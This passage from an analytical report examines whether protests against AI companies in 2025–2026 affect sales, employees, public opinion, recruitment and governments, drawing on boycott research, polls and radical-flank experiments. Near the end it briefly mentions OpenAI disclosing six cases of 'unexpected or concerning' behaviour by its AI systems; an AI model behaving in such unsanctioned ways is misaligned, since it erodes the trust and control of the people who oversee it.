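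Lost sales were less important than boycotters tend to assume. Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* (2017) quotes King as saying that "the typical boycott doesn't have much impact on sales revenue". One reason is that people who denounce a company may keep buying from it out of habit. Others may never have been its customers, like animal-rights activists who boycott a chain of chicken restaurants. King found that media attention predicted success better than the number of people who signed a petition or stopped buying.

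This applies to private companies better than the share-price research does, because a company needs a good reputation whether or not it has public shareholders. It supports the theory Callender gave Tom's Hardware, that a long fast would work through "bad press". It also suggests that protesters had a better chance in autumn 2026 than in the spring, because the break-ins had damaged both companies' reputations for security.

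But King's sample contained only boycotts that newspapers had covered, so it cannot show what happens to the many that get no coverage. Publicity alone is also not enough. Several international outlets covered the 2025 fasts, yet UnHerd found that neither company had responded. Researchers who compared longer corporate campaigns from the 1990s and early 2000s found that activists did well against highly visible companies when they also had help from the state or heavy media scrutiny. Protesters at AI offices have so far had little help from the state.

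King also noted in 2017 that boycotts had become so frequent that each might get less attention, and suggested that companies might do better to wait. AI companies have a similar advantage, since in September 2026 a march had to compete for attention with break-ins, resignations and the chief executives' own warnings.

### Effects on employees

No researcher appears to have measured how AI protests affect employees. The evidence consists of organisers' claims, such as Trazzi's report of support inside DeepMind, and conversations that reporters watched on the pavement.

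The order of events suggests that employees may influence protests more than the other way around. On 17 September, marchers urged OpenAI and Anthropic staff to leave their jobs, according to Africanews. Coxon had resigned nine days earlier, and he did not join a demonstration until November.

An anonymous survey could provide better evidence of the protests' effects than another resignation would. Researchers could ask employees whether they had seen a protest, whether they discussed it at work and whether it changed their plans. Comparing offices that had protesters with offices that didn't would help separate the effect of the protests from that of alarming news, which reached everyone.

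### Public opinion and the radical flank

Opinion polls show that many people share the protesters' worries, but not that the protesters caused them. The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether AI's growing use in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while PauseAI formed only in May 2023, so ChatGPT is a much better explanation for the jump than the protests are. Concern did not grow over the next two years of small protests. These figures predate the larger marches of 2026.

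In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or should never build it. The institute campaigns for this position and helps fund PauseAI, which is a reason for some caution about its choice of question. Still, the protesters evidently have a large potential audience.

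Some protests reach many people. When a Pull the Plug activist stood on a chair at a London conference and called the men in charge of AI "completely incompetent", the video received 153,000 likes on Instagram and the Washington Post picked it up, Formosa Deportiva reports. The likes do not show whether anyone changed their mind, and many may have come from people who already agreed.

Nobody seems to have published a survey of attitudes before and after a protest at an AI office. The best available evidence comes from other movements and concerns the radical flank effect, which is how a movement's more extreme wing changes support for its moderate wing.

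*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and, in some versions, a radical one from the same movement. They supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics such as property destruction or violence. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect. The moderate group seemed more reasonable by comparison, and participants identified with it more.

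Even so, radical tactics may not help the cause as a whole. In earlier experiments, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that people usually supported a movement less after learning that it had used highly disruptive or harmful tactics (*The Activist's Dilemma*, 2020). A blockade could therefore make PauseAI look more sensible while making opposition to AI less popular.

Markus Ostarek and colleagues found a flank effect outside the laboratory. They surveyed about 1,400 people before and after a week in November 2022 when Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, disrupted the M25 motorway around London. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth. The rise was small, and the study had no comparison group unexposed to the protests, so something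 else that week could have contributed.

Maxime Fournes of PauseAI Global expects the opposite for AI. He told the Guardian that direct action is "extremely counterproductive" and would provoke "an immune response" from society. He also thinks AI companies would use such action to portray the whole movement as criminal. Fournes has an interest in this argument because his group obeys the law, but the experiments on disruptive tactics partly support his view.

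The result may depend on whether the public can tell the groups apart. Friends of the Earth was widely known in Britain long before Just Stop Oil existed. Few people have heard of PauseAI, and its name is easy to confuse with Stop AI or Stop the AI Race. After the attack on Sam Altman's home, a Fortune (2026) headline described both PauseAI and Stop AI as "facing questions". If people see a single movement, the radicals cannot make the moderates look better by contrast.

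Different tactics may also have different effects. A fast mainly harms the person fasting, and the Stop AI blockade of February 2025 closed an office that was already empty. Both are much less disruptive to the public than a motorway protest. Researchers could cheaply run an experiment on AI protest by showing some people a report of a PauseAI march and others the same report with a Stop AI blockade added, then asking both groups what they think of PauseAI and of a pause in AI development.

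### Whether news brings out the protesters

PauseAI's recruitment figures are unusually detailed for a small movement. After the Hugging Face incident, weekly sign-ups doubled from about 50 to about 100. In the week of Coxon's warning there were 681, nearly seven times the new rate. *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*, a Croatian report from srednja.hr, also credits the figures to the Guardian.

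The Guardian article also mentions a fourfold jump in August and September, which roughly fits the weekly numbers. Eight weeks at 100 and one at 681 would average about 165 a week, a little over three times the earlier rate.

Alarming news appears to draw people into the protests. Emma, a 28-year-old bartender, joined Pull the Plug after the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation. She had never taken direct action before she helped interrupt the Nvidia dinner. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK noticed more interest while handing out leaflets at Brixton tube station, where someone came over to talk every few minutes. PauseAI UK's organisers expect the group to grow mainly because of progress in AI itself.

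But in the week of the 681 sign-ups, PauseAI also held protests in Paris, London and Berlin, and some of the new volunteers may have joined because of those. The group could check by comparing sign-ups across countries. If they jumped just as much where nobody protested, the news was probably responsible. The group could also ask new volunteers where they had heard of PauseAI.

Online sign-ups do not quickly lead to large protests. Only dozens of people joined the march in San Francisco the week after Coxon's warning. The comparison is imperfect because Trazzi's group organised the march, rather than PauseAI, and it took place on a working day.

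Attendance records go back further in London. PauseAI UK's biggest protest had fewer than 50 people in early 2025, and Transformer estimated about 300 at the February 2026 march. The group very roughly estimates that attendance doubles every seven months. At that rate, its march in late November should have drawn about 730 people. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports only "hundreds", which fits either strong growth or hardly any.

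Alarming news about AI also helps protests get coverage. Yeni Şafak presented the November march as a response to months of incidents, and Africanews explained the September one by citing six cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour that OpenAI had just disclosed. A march that would have received little coverage in a quiet week becomes part of a larger story. Protests can generate coverage without such news, as the fasts of 2025 did, but the sign-up figures show no comparable jump from a protest without it.

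People also join campaigns against AI for local reasons. Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a charity better known for defending green belt land, says its supporter list grew from 400 to 4,000 as companies planned at least 21 data centres in Scotland. Its supporters study cooling systems and power supplies and send freedom of information requests. People may be more likely to join a campaign about a data centre planned near them than one at an AI company's office in a distant city.

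### Effects on governments

The clearest link between PauseAI and a government institution is a debate in the British Parliament in December 2025. PauseAI UK says that it proposed the debate, briefed all MPs and drafted some of the speeches. Several MPs who had signed its letter to Hassabis took part. This is better evidence of influence than timing alone, because the organisers can point to what they did. But the debate resulted more from lobbying than from demonstrations, and because it was held in Westminster Hall, it could not change the law.

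In the United States, policy has mostly gone against the marchers. They wanted binding limits on AI, but in late September President Trump said he wanted the companies to "self-police". Some of the companies had also asked for binding rules, so his refusal does not show that only the protesters lack influence.

Protest might also weaken a company's influence over politicians. Research on American boycotts has found that targeted companies gave significantly less to election campaigns, and that politicians returned a larger share of the money. The students who occupied the lobby of OpenAI's Washington building in August 2026 wanted that kind of result. Campaign finance records could show whether politicians refund donations from AI companies and their executives, but they would be less useful for super PACs such as Leading the Future, which spend money on elections themselves instead of donating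 it to candidates.
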